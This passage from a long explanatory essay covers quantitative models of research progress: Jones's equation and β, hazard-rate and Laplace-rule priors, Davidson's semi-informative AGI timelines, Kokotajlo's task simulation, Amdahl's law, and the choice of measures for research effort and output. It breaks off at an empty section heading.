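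A count of ideas is a poor guide to β. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* describes research by Teresa Fort and colleagues, who find in more than four decades of company data that firms are not getting fewer ideas per research dollar. That is compatible with a positive β, because in Jones's model patents per researcher can stay constant while each patent adds a smaller percentage to productivity. They also find that ideas have not become harder to turn into company growth, which fits the thin-tailed version less well.

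### Why technologies improve at different rates

The performance of 28 technologies, including electric motors and magnetic resonance imaging, has improved roughly exponentially, but at rates from 3% to 65% a year. Design researchers have proposed that this is because all technologies draw on one growing pool of ideas but differ in how easily they can use it.

Products differ in how many parts a single change affects. In 2011, McNerney, Farmer, Redner and Trancik modelled a product in which changing one component also alters the cost of others, and developers keep a change only if it makes the whole product cheaper. If each change affects d components, including the one developers meant to change, cost falls as the number of attempts to the power −1/d, so more connected designs improve more slowly.

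The other difference is how strongly performance responds to a change in size or another design variable. Shrinking the features on a chip by 10% raises the number of computations per second in a given volume by more than a third, because performance varies with at least the third power of feature size. Making a blast furnace 10% larger in each dimension raises its capacity per dollar by at most 10%.

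If a is this power, the rate of improvement is the growth rate of the pool of ideas multiplied by a/d. A product with a = 3 and d = 1 improves nine times as fast as one with a = 1 and d = 3. The ratio a/d would have to vary about 22-fold to cover the range from 3% to 65%. The explanation gives the right kind of variation, but it needs independent measurements of a and d across many technologies before it can count as a prediction.

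It also explains why the pool might stop growing. In the simulation, ideas combine in pairs with a fixed chance of success, and the pool grows exponentially at first. If no combination may use the same basic idea twice, ten basic ideas allow only 1,023 combinations, and growth stalls once the search has found them all. Further growth then requires new basic ideas from advances in science. In runs that began with five basic ideas and added new ones slowly, the pool grew at 4–5.5% per time step instead of almost 12%, and repeatedly stagnated. This resembles Evenson and Kislev's account, in which applied research depends on basic research.

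The simulation has no term for research effort, so it cannot be used to predict the effect of doubling the number of researchers. But a modeller can add one by assuming that every attempt takes the same effort. Performance then grows as accumulated effort raised to the power a/d, which gives Jones's equation with λ = 1 and β = d/a. This matches Kortum's result, with two properties that engineers can examine directly in place of k.

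### Choosing β

For research that repeatedly tests whole techniques, such as screening chemical compounds, the sizes of past improvements give a rough value of β. Under a Pareto tail, the logarithm of the ratio of a new record to the previous one averages 1/k, so an average of 0.25 implies that k is about 4. A constant β is reasonable only if these proportional improvements have not shrunk over time. If they have, the simulation should let β rise with A, or at least include higher values for later years in its Monte Carlo range.

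Where new results create many new combinations, β values between 1 and 2 have some theoretical support, but only while researchers can discard bad combinations with little effort. Once each candidate needs an expensive experiment, β should be higher. If a modeller counts only applied researchers as effort, the estimated β will be too low, because the model attributes to them gains that came from basic research shifting the distribution. Adding a separate term for outside progress avoids this error.

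For an engineered product, d/a is a useful check on a value of β taken from historical data. A redesign that separates the components can lower β, so fitting a constant β across such a redesign would mix data from two different technologies.

These values all depend on how progress is measured. Replacing A with its square halves β, because A² grows twice as fast as A in percentage terms. Switching to a logarithmic scale also changes the shape of the tail. Stockfish's Elo rating is roughly a logarithm of the program's efficiency, so an exponential tail in Elo points is a Pareto tail in efficiency. The same search therefore has a rising β when progress is measured in Elo and a constant β when it is measured in efficiency.

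## Estimating when a single breakthrough of unknown difficulty will come

Some forecasts concern a single event, such as the proof of a conjecture or the first profitable fusion reactor, instead of a technology level that rises gradually. The forecaster may know only how much effort people have spent and that they have not yet succeeded.

### The hazard rate

The **hazard rate** h is the chance of success per unit of effort, given that success has not yet come. If h is constant, successes follow a Poisson process, and the chance that effort D passes without one is e^(−hD). With h = 0.01 per researcher-year, there is a 37% chance that 100 researcher-years produce no success, and the average wait is 1/h, or 100 researcher-years. Twenty researchers would take five years to do that much work. If their work partly overlaps, the modeller can count effort as I^λ, as in Jones's equation.

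Usually nobody knows h. Suppose a problem is equally likely to be easy, with h = 1/50, or hard, with h = 1/1,000. The estimated chance of success per unit of effort starts at about 1%. An easy problem has a 14% chance of remaining unsolved after 100 units of effort, and a hard one has a 90% chance. After 100 units without success, the probability that the problem is easy therefore drops from 50% to 13%, and the estimated chance per unit drops to 0.35%. The estimate drops because the failures make it more likely that the problem was hard from the beginning, whereas in a model with a positive β the problem itself becomes harder.

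### A rule for the chance of discovery

A simple prior for h is an exponential distribution with mean 1/E0, where E0 is a number the forecaster chooses. Its density is E0 e^(−E0 h). Multiplying this by e^(−hE) and integrating over h gives the chance that past effort E produces no success, which is E0/(E0 + E). The chance of no success through E + D is E0/(E0 + E + D). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that further effort D also fails, so

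chance of discovery = D/(E0 + E + D)

The prior weight E0 is the amount of effort that, before work starts, has a 50% chance of being enough to achieve the breakthrough. After E units of effort without success, the median further effort needed is E0 + E.

Suppose that E0 = 300 and E = 100, and that effort has grown by 20% a year for a long time. Total effort has therefore grown at the same rate, so today's effort is 100 × ln 1.2, or about 18.2 units a year. The table gives the chance of discovery within ten years for this E0 and two other values.

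| Effort over the next ten years | Units added | E0 = 30 | E0 = 300 | E0 = 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at today's level | 182 | 58% | 31% | 6% |
| Keeps growing by 20% a year | 519 | 80% | 56% | 14% |

With E0 = 300 and constant effort, the chance of success in a given year, if it has not come earlier, falls from 4.4% in the first year to 3.1% in the tenth. With growing effort, it rises from 4.8% to 11.2%, because effort grows faster than the estimated hazard rate falls.

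### Laplace's rule and the length of a trial

The choice of E0 matters so much that forecasters have looked for a prior that doesn't need it. Laplace's rule of succession is the classic attempt. It models the past as a series of trials with the same unknown chance of success, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely at the outset. After N failures and no successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(N + 2).

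*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) applies this rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. If each year from the founding of AI research in 1956 to 2020 counts as a failed trial, the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20% chance by 2036. Davidson rejects this result because the same rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance within the first ten years.

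The answer from Laplace's rule can also depend on how long a trial is. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, give the example of a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. The chance of another ten years without one is 67% if a trial is a decade but 52% if it is a year. Sevilla and Erdil remove this dependence by working in continuous time. If nothing has happened in a period T, the chance that nothing happens in a further period t is 1/(1 + t/T), which is 50% in this example.

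This is the rule D/(E0 + E + D) with E0 = 0 and effort measured in time. It still gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036, and it gives a project that started a month ago a 50% chance of success within the next month. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the rule performs poorly when there was good reason to expect a long wait and the observation period has been short.

Their formula also makes a hidden assumption by adding one imaginary success to the record. Without it, a prior that favours no unit of time puts so much weight on very low rates that the calculated chance of a future success is zero if none has been observed. The addition can matter even when some events have occurred. Chile had three earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more between 2010 and 2015. In 2022, the calculated chance of no more before 2030 was 38% without the imaginary success and 23% with their recommended formula, which includes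 it.

### Spreading difficulty over orders of magnitude

Another approach puts the prior directly on the total effort required. In a 2014 essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt assumes that a problem is solved once total effort reaches a fixed but unknown threshold. Complete ignorance of the threshold's scale leads to a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of success per unit of effort is a constant divided by the effort already spent. Sevilla and Erdil's rule is the case where that constant is 1.

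Cotton-Barratt thinks a log-uniform distribution is easier to use. If the threshold lies between x and y, the chance of success before total effort reaches z is ln(z/x)/ln(y/x), so every doubling of total effort within the range has the same chance of success. He proposes this distribution for problems where no tenfold range of difficulty contains more than about 30% of the probability, so y must be at least 2,000 times x.

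Once E units of effort have failed, the lower limit no longer matters, and the chance that a further D units succeed is ln((E + D)/E)/ln(y/E). With E = 100 and y = 10,000, the chance of success within ten more years is 23% at today's effort and 40% if effort keeps growing. Raising y to 100,000 reduces these figures to 15% and 26%. The forecaster still has to guess y, but an upper limit on difficulty may be easier to discuss than E0.

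A log-uniform prior fits badly if part of the work is predictable. A project that includes 1,000 units of routine work has zero probability of being finished with fewer. If a slow but reliable method would take 100,000 units, much of the probability belongs near that figure.

With the upper limit y, the chance of success per unit of effort falls until total effort reaches about 37% of y and then rises, because the model is certain of success by y. Under the rule with E0, the chance per unit never stops falling, so that rule does not suit a forecaster who is confident of a deadline. Davidson gives the example of someone who is sure that AGI needs more than 10^20 computing operations and 90% sure that it needs no more than 10^40. If each tenfold increase in computation is a trial, fitting the rule to these beliefs makes AGI more likely than not by 10^23. A log-uniform distribution over the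 same range reaches 50% only at about 10^31.

### Davidson's 2021 forecast

For his own forecast, Davidson replaces Laplace's initial 50% with a first-trial probability based on comparable projects, and calls the result a semi-informative prior. In his standard version, the first-trial probability is 1/300, which is equivalent to E0 = 299. With years as trials, the chance of AGI by 2036 is then 16/(299 + 64 + 16), or 4.2%.

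The value 1/300 comes from four reference classes:

- Research fields have often achieved ambitious goals. Davidson lists 11 successes with a median duration of 75 years. After allowing for the selection of successful cases, he arrives at a conservative estimate of 1/300, or a 25% chance within a century. He considers this class the most relevant.
- Research fields are currently trying to build perhaps ten technologies that would transform society, and few of them are likely to succeed in any one decade. This suggests a value below 1/100.
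- Only about two past developments changed work and society as much as AGI might, which suggests a value below 1/130.
- Mathematicians solve about one in 170 notable open conjectures each year. The data are the best of the four, but Davidson considers this class the least relevant.

He calls all four arguments fairly weak and prefers a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100.

A count of years ignores how fast the field is growing, so Davidson tries a second definition, in which a trial is a 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far. This definition fits Jones's law with λ = 1 if each percentage gain in A is equally likely to bring AGI, because under that law each 1% increase in accumulated effort eventually raises A by a fixed percentage. He sets the first-trial probability so that a field growing by 4.3% a year, the average for research in the United States, gets the same forecast as before.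 AI research was growing by about 11% a year, judging by its published papers, so each calendar year counted as roughly 2.5 ordinary years. That gives about 159 past trials and 40 more by 2036, so the probability of AGI by then is 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%. The forecast less than triples because faster growth also increases the number of past failures.

In the third definition, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used to develop an AI system. Davidson assumed that computation would become 100 times cheaper by 2036. The estimated chance of AGI by then was about 7% if spending on the largest system reached $100 million and 13% if it reached $100 billion. Averaging these with estimates based on the computation done by a human brain and by evolution raised the central figure to 15%.

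| Definition of a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting only from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson gave the three definitions equal initial weight, assigned a 10% probability to AGI being impossible, and then reduced the weight of versions that had assigned a high probability to AGI before 2020. His overall forecast, published in March 2021, was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 (with plausible values from 1% to 18%) and a 20% chance by 2100.

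The forecast also shows that the failures up to 2020 should count only slightly against AGI. Under the calendar-year rule, 64 failed years lower the annual chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. A forecaster who gave AGI a 1% chance of arriving by 2036 must have expected, when research began, that it would take many centuries.

### Objections to the method

The estimate depends on the start date, which may seem arbitrary because philosophers were already trying to describe thought as a system of symbols in the 1600s. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, starting the count in 2000 gives 4.8%, starting in 1650 gives 2.3%, and starting in 5000 BC gives 0.2%. Davidson replies that an ancient year saw far less technological progress than a modern one, so it should count as a small fraction of a trial. With that correction, even a start in 5000 BC gives about 3%. The reply works less well for an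 initially optimistic forecaster. In the researcher-year row of the table, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raises the high estimate from 15% to 25%.

One reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explanation of Davidson's report, objects that research has no clear first trial to assign a probability to. Davidson addresses this by choosing the chance of success over a longer period, such as 10% in the first 20 years, and deriving the first-trial probability from that. Dividing the period into months instead of years then makes almost no difference. The objection therefore does not weaken the method much, although the 10% is still a judgement.

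The assumption that every trial has the same chance is more doubtful. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a forum discussion, includes the objection that later attempts should be more likely to succeed because technology improves. Davidson tested a version in which AGI needs several independent achievements. If the chance of AGI within the first century stays the same, the forecast for 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred. The change is small because the forecaster is assumed to know only that at least one achievement is missing. Knowing how many are missing can change the forecast much more. Under Laplace's original rule, the 20% chance by 2036 falls to 4% if two independent achievements are still missing, and to 0.8% if three are.

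The method is robust mainly because it leaves out partial progress. A year in which AI systems improve enormously but fall short of AGI lowers the annual chance as much as a year without any improvement. Davidson accepts this and offers his result as a starting point for people to adjust with other evidence. For example, a forecaster who can rule out AGI before the end of 2025 can count the years until then as failures in advance, which lowers Davidson's central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8% to 4.6%.

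*New Paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes another response, in which Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen used a Pareto distribution to forecast when it would become clear how much more progress AGI needs, instead of when AGI would arrive. This suits a method that uses no information about partial progress, but it cannot give a date for AGI itself.

Treating AI as a single event also fits poorly because its abilities arrive at different times. Davidson's definition requires AI to be able to do virtually every cognitive task, so a system that falls just short counts the same as one that can do none. He concedes that his judgements about the first-trial probability might not change if the definition became slightly easier or harder. This is a serious weakness when estimating when AI will do a particular share of research.

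### Using the method alongside measured progress

Davidson says in his appendix that the method is less useful when people can measure how far a technology has come and how fast it is improving, as they can with the number of transistors on a chip. AI forecasters now have such measures, including METR's time horizon, and can model continuous progress directly. The single-event method remains useful for obstacles that those measures might not reveal, such as the need for a new training method before AI systems can do some part of research.

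A simulation can include such an obstacle by drawing the further effort it requires. If u is a random number between 0 and 1, the rule gives

D = (E0 + E) × u/(1 − u)

The program draws u once per run and removes the obstacle when further effort reaches D. With E0 = 300 and E = 100, half of the runs overcome it within 22 years if effort stays at today's level, or within 9 years if effort keeps growing by 20% a year. The slowest tenth of runs take more than 197 years with constant effort and more than 20 years with growing effort.

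Fixing the hazard rate at its current estimate of 1/400 in every run overstates the chance of discovery within ten years, giving 37% instead of 31% at constant effort and 73% instead of 56% with growing effort. This is because a fixed rate leaves out the possibility that the problem is much harder than the current estimate implies.

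## Simulating research projects and tasks one by one

Jones's equation has one number for research effort and one for difficulty. A forecaster can instead simulate separate research projects and see what overall rate of progress results. Daniel Kokotajlo, now one of the AI Futures forecasters, posted such a program, *Simulation of technological progress (work in progress)*, on the forum LessWrong in February 2020. He wrote it in NetLogo, a free programming environment for simulating many interacting parts, and it was his first coding project.

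### How the projects and tasks work

Each project is a list of tasks of various types. When the simulated civilisation finishes a project, it gains a bonus of new and faster tasks. The program draws the lists, the starting speeds and the bonuses at random, mostly from exponential distributions.

Returns diminish for three reasons. First, quick projects finish first and leave the harder ones. Second, harder projects need exponentially more tasks and types of task. Third, the program draws a random speed for each task in a bonus and keeps the new speed only if it beats the current best, so the record rule from the random-search models applies to each task.

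Returns also increase in two ways. Faster tasks shorten later projects, and new types of task make further projects possible, some of them easy.

The user chooses one of four settings for research effort:

- Every project that the civilisation is able to do goes ahead at once, as if science had unlimited funding.
- The civilisation works on 100 doable projects at a time, which represents a fixed budget.
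- Effort grows with the number of completed projects.
- Effort grows with the average speed at which current technology does tasks.

The user can also block improvement in some types of task, either for the whole run or until technology reaches a chosen level.

### What Kokotajlo saw

Kokotajlo reported exponential or faster growth in the number of completed projects. In some runs this number followed a straight line on a logarithmic scale and then turned almost vertical. He never saw stagnation after steady exponential growth. The share of tasks that research had sped up rose in jumps, but roughly linearly, from 0 to 100%. Because that share cannot pass 100%, it would look unremarkable even while the number of completed projects was growing explosively.

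Most settings changed how long a run took but not the shape of the curve. These were impressions from a handful of runs, and Kokotajlo had not compared the settings systematically.

He had predicted that progress would slow a great deal if effort stopped growing with technology. He was confused to find that progress still took off with a fixed budget of 100 projects. This is probably because fixing the budget removes only one of two feedback loops. Each task still takes less time as technology improves, so the same 100 projects complete more and more work each year. In Jones's equation, this resembles the case in which the technology supplies its own research effort.

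### One slow task in ten

Suppose a project consists of ten one-month tasks, done one after another. If nine of them become ten times faster, the project takes 0.9 + 1 = 1.9 months instead of ten, so it is 5.3 times faster. The tenth task's share of the time rises from 10% to 53%. Making the nine tasks a hundred times faster than at the start shortens the project only to 1.09 months, and however fast they become, the project can't become more than ten times faster.

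If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes 1/(1 − p + p/s) times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who presented it in 1967.

The slow task has a larger effect when finished projects speed up later research. Suppose each finished project doubles the speed of the nine tasks but leaves the tenth unchanged. The table compares this case with one without the tenth task.

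| Project | Length with the tenth task (months) | Finished in month | Length without it (months) | Finished in month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 15.5 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 18.8 | 2.3 | 15.8 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 20.9 | 1.1 | 16.9 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 22.4 | 0.6 | 17.4 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 25.9 | 0.07 | 17.9 |

Infinitely many projects finish by month 18 without the tenth task, but when it is included, the civilisation has finished only two by then and eventually completes about one a month. The slow task sets a minimum length for each round of research, like the minimum generation time that Ord describes.

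If a later discovery makes the tenth task ten times faster, projects suddenly speed up. After seven projects, the other nine tasks together take only 0.07 months, so the discovery cuts the next project from 1.07 months to 0.17. Kokotajlo at first thought he was seeing something similar, because growth seemed to take off when almost every task was doable and improving. He dropped this explanation when growth also took off with a substantial share of the task types off limits.

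That result is consistent with Amdahl's law because some projects may contain no off-limits task. If a fifth of all task types are off limits and the program picks types independently, a project with five types avoids them 33% of the time, compared with 1% for a project with twenty. Small projects can therefore keep getting faster, while most large ones cannot. Since small projects tend to finish first, growth might still level off in a longer simulation.

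### Objections and replies

The hasty assumptions that worried Kokotajlo included the program's probability distributions. A small change in the code can greatly change the best speed the program draws. If it draws task speeds from an exponential distribution with mean 1, the best of 100 draws averages about 5 and the best of 10,000 about 10. If it draws task times from the same distribution, the shortest of 100 averages 0.01 and the shortest of 10,000 averages 0.0001, so the best speeds are about 100 and 10,000. A programmer could easily choose either version without noticing that the distribution of speeds has a thin tail in the first and a very fat one in the second.

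He also worried that every project has a single list of tasks, whereas researchers can often take another route, such as replacing some difficult thinking with a brute-force computer search. In the ten-task example, suppose that thirty ordinary tasks can replace the slow one. When ordinary tasks are ten times faster than at the start, taking this route lengthens the project from 1.9 months to 3.9. Once they are a hundred times faster, it shortens the project from 1.09 months to 0.39, and the tenfold limit no longer applies. A program with only one route per project therefore exaggerates bottlenecks. How far computing power can replace other inputs is also a central dispute in models of AI research.

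One commenter objected that the simulation has no time scale, so stagnation could be a year away or 100,000 years away. He suggested that a thousand programmers could each write a model of technological progress, and that the share of models in which growth stalls would at least inform a prior. Kokotajlo replied that this was roughly his hope. He thought the program might show that a long period of exponential growth is more likely to speed up than to slow down, unless civilisation reaches physical limits in almost every field. But the share would depend on the programmers' habits as much as on technology. Kokotajlo had not yet tried to write a version in which growth stalls after an exponential period.

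Another commenter noted that the program has no separate firms, so it cannot model the difference between rapid progress inside one company and progress spread over many. It also has no project whose bonus makes every other task easy at once. Kokotajlo accepted the point about firms and hoped to add competing groups later. He still found it somewhat interesting that explosive growth appeared in a program that does not model intelligence as a single quantity or AI as a single invention. This hardly changed his views, because he had never given much weight to objections to an intelligence explosion on those grounds.

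A third commenter thought the curves resembled the history of world output, with a large speed-up but no jump. Kokotajlo mostly agreed, but said a few runs looked like a steady exponential that suddenly steepened. He added that some curves might have been logistic, so the runs he called singularities might not have kept accelerating.

### Logic circuits as technologies

In Kokotajlo's program, a finished project is only a random bonus. *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (Arthur and Polak, 2004) instead simulates the invention of real but tiny technologies, logic circuits. The program starts with one logic gate, NAND, whose output is 0 only when both inputs are 1. At each step it wires together up to 12 existing circuits at random and tests the result against a list of needs, such as adding two binary numbers. It keeps a new circuit that comes closer to a need than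 any existing one, or that does the same job with fewer parts, and can then use that circuit as a component.

With a short list of needs chosen to lead towards addition, the program took no more than 64,000 steps to build a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. More than 10^177,554 functions have the same numbers of inputs and outputs as this circuit, so a direct random search would almost certainly have failed. When Arthur and Polak removed one intermediate need, the full adder, which adds three single bits, the program did not find even a 2-bit adder in a million steps. With a broad list of needs, some runs took more than 675,000 steps to build a 4-bit adder.

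In the simulation in Arthur's *An Experiment in Evolution*, progress came in bursts. For example, a full adder might appear after 32,000 steps, with 2-, 3- and 4-bit adders following fairly quickly. A trend line fitted to the quiet period would miss the burst. The order of inventions also differed between runs, as did the complex needs that remained unmet.

Arthur and Polak report that their results hardly changed in extensive experiments with other settings. But the list of needs, which they wrote themselves, affected the results enormously. Random functions worked less well as intermediate needs because complex circuits could no longer grow by repeating simple patterns. Kokotajlo's worry about hidden assumptions therefore applies here too.

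### Numbers as technologies

*Adder* (Korhonen and Kasmire, 2012) replaces circuits with arithmetic, partly because the circuit program is hard to write and offers a limited choice of needs. In the model, technologies are numbers and needs are target numbers. The model starts from 1, and a random draw might produce 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, which uses eight ones. The next draw might combine five of these fours with two ones to make 10, which uses 42 ones in total. If someone later finds the shortest way to make 4, 1 + 1 + 1 + 1, the total for the 10 drops to 22 without any further work on the 10 itself.

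The modeller can also forbid some numbers, which stand for technologies that don't work. If 3 is forbidden, a developer can't get from 2 to 4 by adding 1 at a time, but can add 2 and 2. Korhonen and Kasmire found that technology can progress without early, simple needs when nearly all numbers are allowed. Arthur and Polak's finding that complex technologies need stepping stones therefore depends on how many of the possible technologies work.

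In a preliminary experiment, Korhonen and Kasmire forbade 40% of the numbers and compared developers who knew every component and need exactly with developers who began with 80% uncertainty. The perfectly informed developers soon got stuck, while the uncertain ones made mistakes that carried them past forbidden numbers. Korhonen and Kasmire suggest that uncertainty may be necessary for technological progress. But the developers added one component at a time and saw only needs next to those already met. When they could see every need, the perfectly informed ones quickly reached all the targets. The experiment therefore seems to show more clearly that short-sighted search hinders developers than that uncertainty helps them.

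### What a systematic test would vary

Suyama and Sato (2020), in *Investigation into Open-Ended Fitness Landscape through Evolutionary Logical Circuits*, come closer to a systematic test. They modified Arthur and Polak's program so that one, two, four or eight agents each build a circuit in every trial and share the useful ones. They ran each version 20 times with 16 needs, for up to 100,000 trials per run. The agents met every need in two runs with two agents, 11 of the 19 usable runs with four, and all 20 runs with eight.

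The median run took about 94,000 trials with four agents and 51,000 with eight. Doubling the effort therefore made the search about 1.8 times as fast, which implies a duplication parameter λ of about 0.88. But the runs with eight agents took from 37,000 to 77,000 trials, so a λ of 0.75 or 1 would also fit the data. A single run of each version could easily have suggested a λ below zero or above 1.

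A similar test of Kokotajlo's program would vary the effort settings, the distributions, the share of off-limits tasks and the number of routes per project. It would repeat every combination with different random numbers and use a measure of progress chosen in advance. Some runs should also switch off the faster tasks, to check whether they explain the growth under a fixed budget. Four effort settings, three distributions, five off-limits shares and 20 repetitions make 1,200 runs, which would take about 20 hours at about a minute each. A sensitivity analysis could then show which choices affect the results most.

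### Detail and calibration

A simulation of separate tasks can represent a bottleneck, a burst of progress after a quiet period or an invention that makes others obsolete, which Jones's equation with constant parameters cannot. This detail is especially useful if AI systems automate some research tasks long before others, because the remaining tasks then determine the pace of research.

This approach requires estimating many unknowns. With 100 types of task, a modeller who needs a starting speed, a frequency and a rate of improvement for each must find 300 numbers, whereas Jones's equation has three parameters. Historical data rarely include how long each kind of research task took. The modeller must also decide how much calendar time a step represents, and a wrong choice shifts every date. Some forecasters have moved towards less detail for similar reasons. Kwa, for example, cut the AI Futures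 model's 33 parameters to eight for METR and considers the result more understandable and robust.

A detailed simulation can be useful even if it is uncalibrated, because it provides an artificial history on which to test a simpler method. In the ten-task example with the slow task, the first three projects take 10, 5.5 and 3.25 months, so project length falls by an average of 43% each time. A forecaster who extends that pattern predicts infinitely many projects by about month 23. In the simulation, the civilisation has finished five by then, and its rate is levelling off towards one project a month.

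## Choosing measures of research effort and of progress

To fit Jones's law of motion to a real technology, a modeller needs figures for research effort I and the technology level A over the same years. Nobody can directly measure how much useful research a staff did or how good a field's methods are, so the modeller has to use a countable proxy for each. The choice of proxies can change the estimate of r severalfold, because under steady growth r is the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of I.

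### Counting research effort

The simplest measure of effort is headcount. It treats all researchers as equally productive and leaves out their equipment. Research spending includes equipment, but it also rises with salaries, so economists often divide it by a researcher's wage to get an "effective number of researchers". This number can stay flat even when resources increase greatly. Clancy, in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, gives the example of an industry that spends $20 million on research in 1950, when a scientist earns $20,000, and $80 million in 2000, when a scientist earns $80,000 (all adjusted for inflation). The effective number is 1,000 in both years. If half the money goes on equipment and materials, the industry employs 500 scientists in both years, but each has four times as much to spend on equipment and materials in 2000.

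Erdil and colleagues add that dividing by wages may not be enough in a field that already receives a lot of money, because the next researcher hired may be less productive than the average one.

For fields without spending data, modellers often count the people who publish papers. Erdil and colleagues did this for several kinds of software, using the subject labels in OpenAlex, a database of research papers. They required two labels for computer vision, "computer vision" and "deep learning", but only one for reinforcement learning. The choice of labels affects how fast the count grows, and the count misses researchers at companies that don't publish.

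Patent counts depend on the law as well as on research. If a legal change doubles the number of patents while research stays the same, measured effort will double without any speedup in progress, and the estimate of λ will be too low. Patents are also a common measure of research output, so the same count can appear on either side of the equation.

The number of experiments measures research effort more directly. Stockfish has a daily record of the tests its volunteers complete, and the number of tests grew by about 23% a year, but few fields keep such records. Test counts also mix two inputs, because they rise when developers have more ideas and when volunteers donate more computer time.

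A model that uses a measure of effort should at least explain progress better than a model in which effort has no effect. Erdil and colleagues find that Stockfish's test counts meet this standard, but that the usual series for researchers in the whole American economy does not at conventional levels of statistical significance.

### Narrow and broad measures

A modeller also has to decide whose research to count. For a chess program, this could be only that program's developers or everyone who writes game-playing software. Suppose a new project grows from 5 people to 50 in a field that has 1,000 others. Research effort rises tenfold if the modeller counts only the project, but by less than 5% if they count the whole field. Narrow measures of a young field usually grow much faster because they start low, and faster growth in I means a lower r.

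AI shows how large the difference can be. According to figures that Tadepalli collects, staff at the leading AI laboratories have grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022, while research and engineering staff across the sector have grown by about 23% a year. If the efficiency of AI software grows 2.5-fold a year, r is about 1.1 with the narrow measure and 4.4 with the broad one. (The law of motion uses continuous growth rates, which are 0.92 for efficiency, 0.86 for laboratory staff and 0.21 for the sector.)

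Whether to count one laboratory's researchers or the whole sector's depends on where the improvements come from. A laboratory uses ideas published elsewhere, so counting only its own staff leaves out some of the work behind its progress. But much of the wider sector may work on products that contribute nothing to the efficiency of the best models. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that leaving out a neighbouring field causes no error if its workforce grows at the same rate as the workforce being counted, though equal growth is unlikely in a young field.

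### The data behind "ideas are getting harder to find"

In 2020, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues published the best-known attempt to match research effort with progress. To measure effort across the American economy, they divided official figures for investment in intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. This measure grew by 5.15% a year from 1948 to 2014, while productivity grew by 1.41%. They acknowledge some of the measure's weaknesses, including that college graduates were a much smaller and more selected group in 1949 than in 2015.

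"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses different measures for each technology. For computer chips, it compares research effort with the number of transistors on a chip, which kept doubling about every two years while effort rose nearly twentyfold. For medicine, it measures effort by the number of clinical trials or scientific articles, and progress by years of life saved.

Bloom and colleagues also looked at many technologies that they left out. One was light, for which the economist William Nordhaus had compiled a long price series that would have been an excellent measure of progress. But light became cheaper because of research on electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, among other things, and Bloom and colleagues did not know how to build an effort series that covered all of it. They reported the cases in which they felt most confident.

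This selection matters because progress in light came partly from replacing one technology with another. Alexey Guzey and co-authors argued in 2021 that most technological progress comes from such replacement. In Clancy's summary of their view, each existing technology may get harder to improve, but people invent cars instead of breeding faster horses. Bloom and colleagues' medical data partly answer this objection, since they cover successive new types of treatment, from antibiotics to gene therapy, and the research effort per year of life saved still rose. They found a similar trend in companies, which can switch to whatever technology pays best but have needed more and more research to increase their sales or market value by a given percentage.

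Guzey and his co-authors also criticise the effort series, arguing that the results change under other reasonable measures, especially for computer chips. Erdil and colleagues think the weak statistical link between the researcher series and American productivity strengthens this criticism. Kressel, in an essay that Clancy cites, objects to transistor counts as a measure of progress because they leave out other improvements in chips, such as energy efficiency.

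Clancy's review finds that steady percentage progress takes growing effort, with few exceptions, whichever measure researchers use. This is good evidence that β is above zero, but much weaker evidence for any particular value, because the critics' objections mostly affect the two growth rates modellers use to calculate β.

### Productivity as what is left over

For a whole economy, the usual measure of A is total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain. Economists calculate its growth by subtraction:

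productivity growth = output growth − a × capital growth − (1 − a) × labour growth

Here a is capital's share of income. If output grows by 3% a year, capital by 4% and labour by 1%, and a is one third, productivity grows by 1%. But a is an estimate. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, infer a share of about 0.45 for the United States from payroll data. With that share, productivity in the example grows by only 0.65%, and r falls by about a third although nothing about research has changed.

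The other terms cause similar problems. One estimate of China's productivity growth from 1978 to 2004, based on official output figures, is 3.6% a year, while another, based on a different output series, is near zero. Productivity can also change for reasons unrelated to technology. It fell in the United States between 1976 and 1983, though Americans presumably did not lose technical knowledge. Clancy cites research that attributes part of the slowdown since 2000 to people spending more on services and moving house less often.

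The choice of scale also matters for a single technology, as it does with Stockfish's Elo points. American corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year between 1980 and 2008, with roughly constant research, so their percentage growth slowed from 1.5% to 1% a year. For such cases, Erdil and colleagues suggest that Jones's equation suits a scale on which exponentially growing effort eventually produces exponential growth in A. Choosing a scale this way makes the equation easier to fit but also assumes part of the answer.

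For AI, even the basic pace of progress depends on the output measure. Douglas and Verstyuk find that the numbers of AI papers and patents have doubled about every ten years since the 1970s or earlier, while measures based on benchmark performance have doubled every two and a half to three years, over shorter periods. With the same effort series, estimates of r would differ by a factor of three or four between the two kinds of measure.

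### How much computation a language model needs

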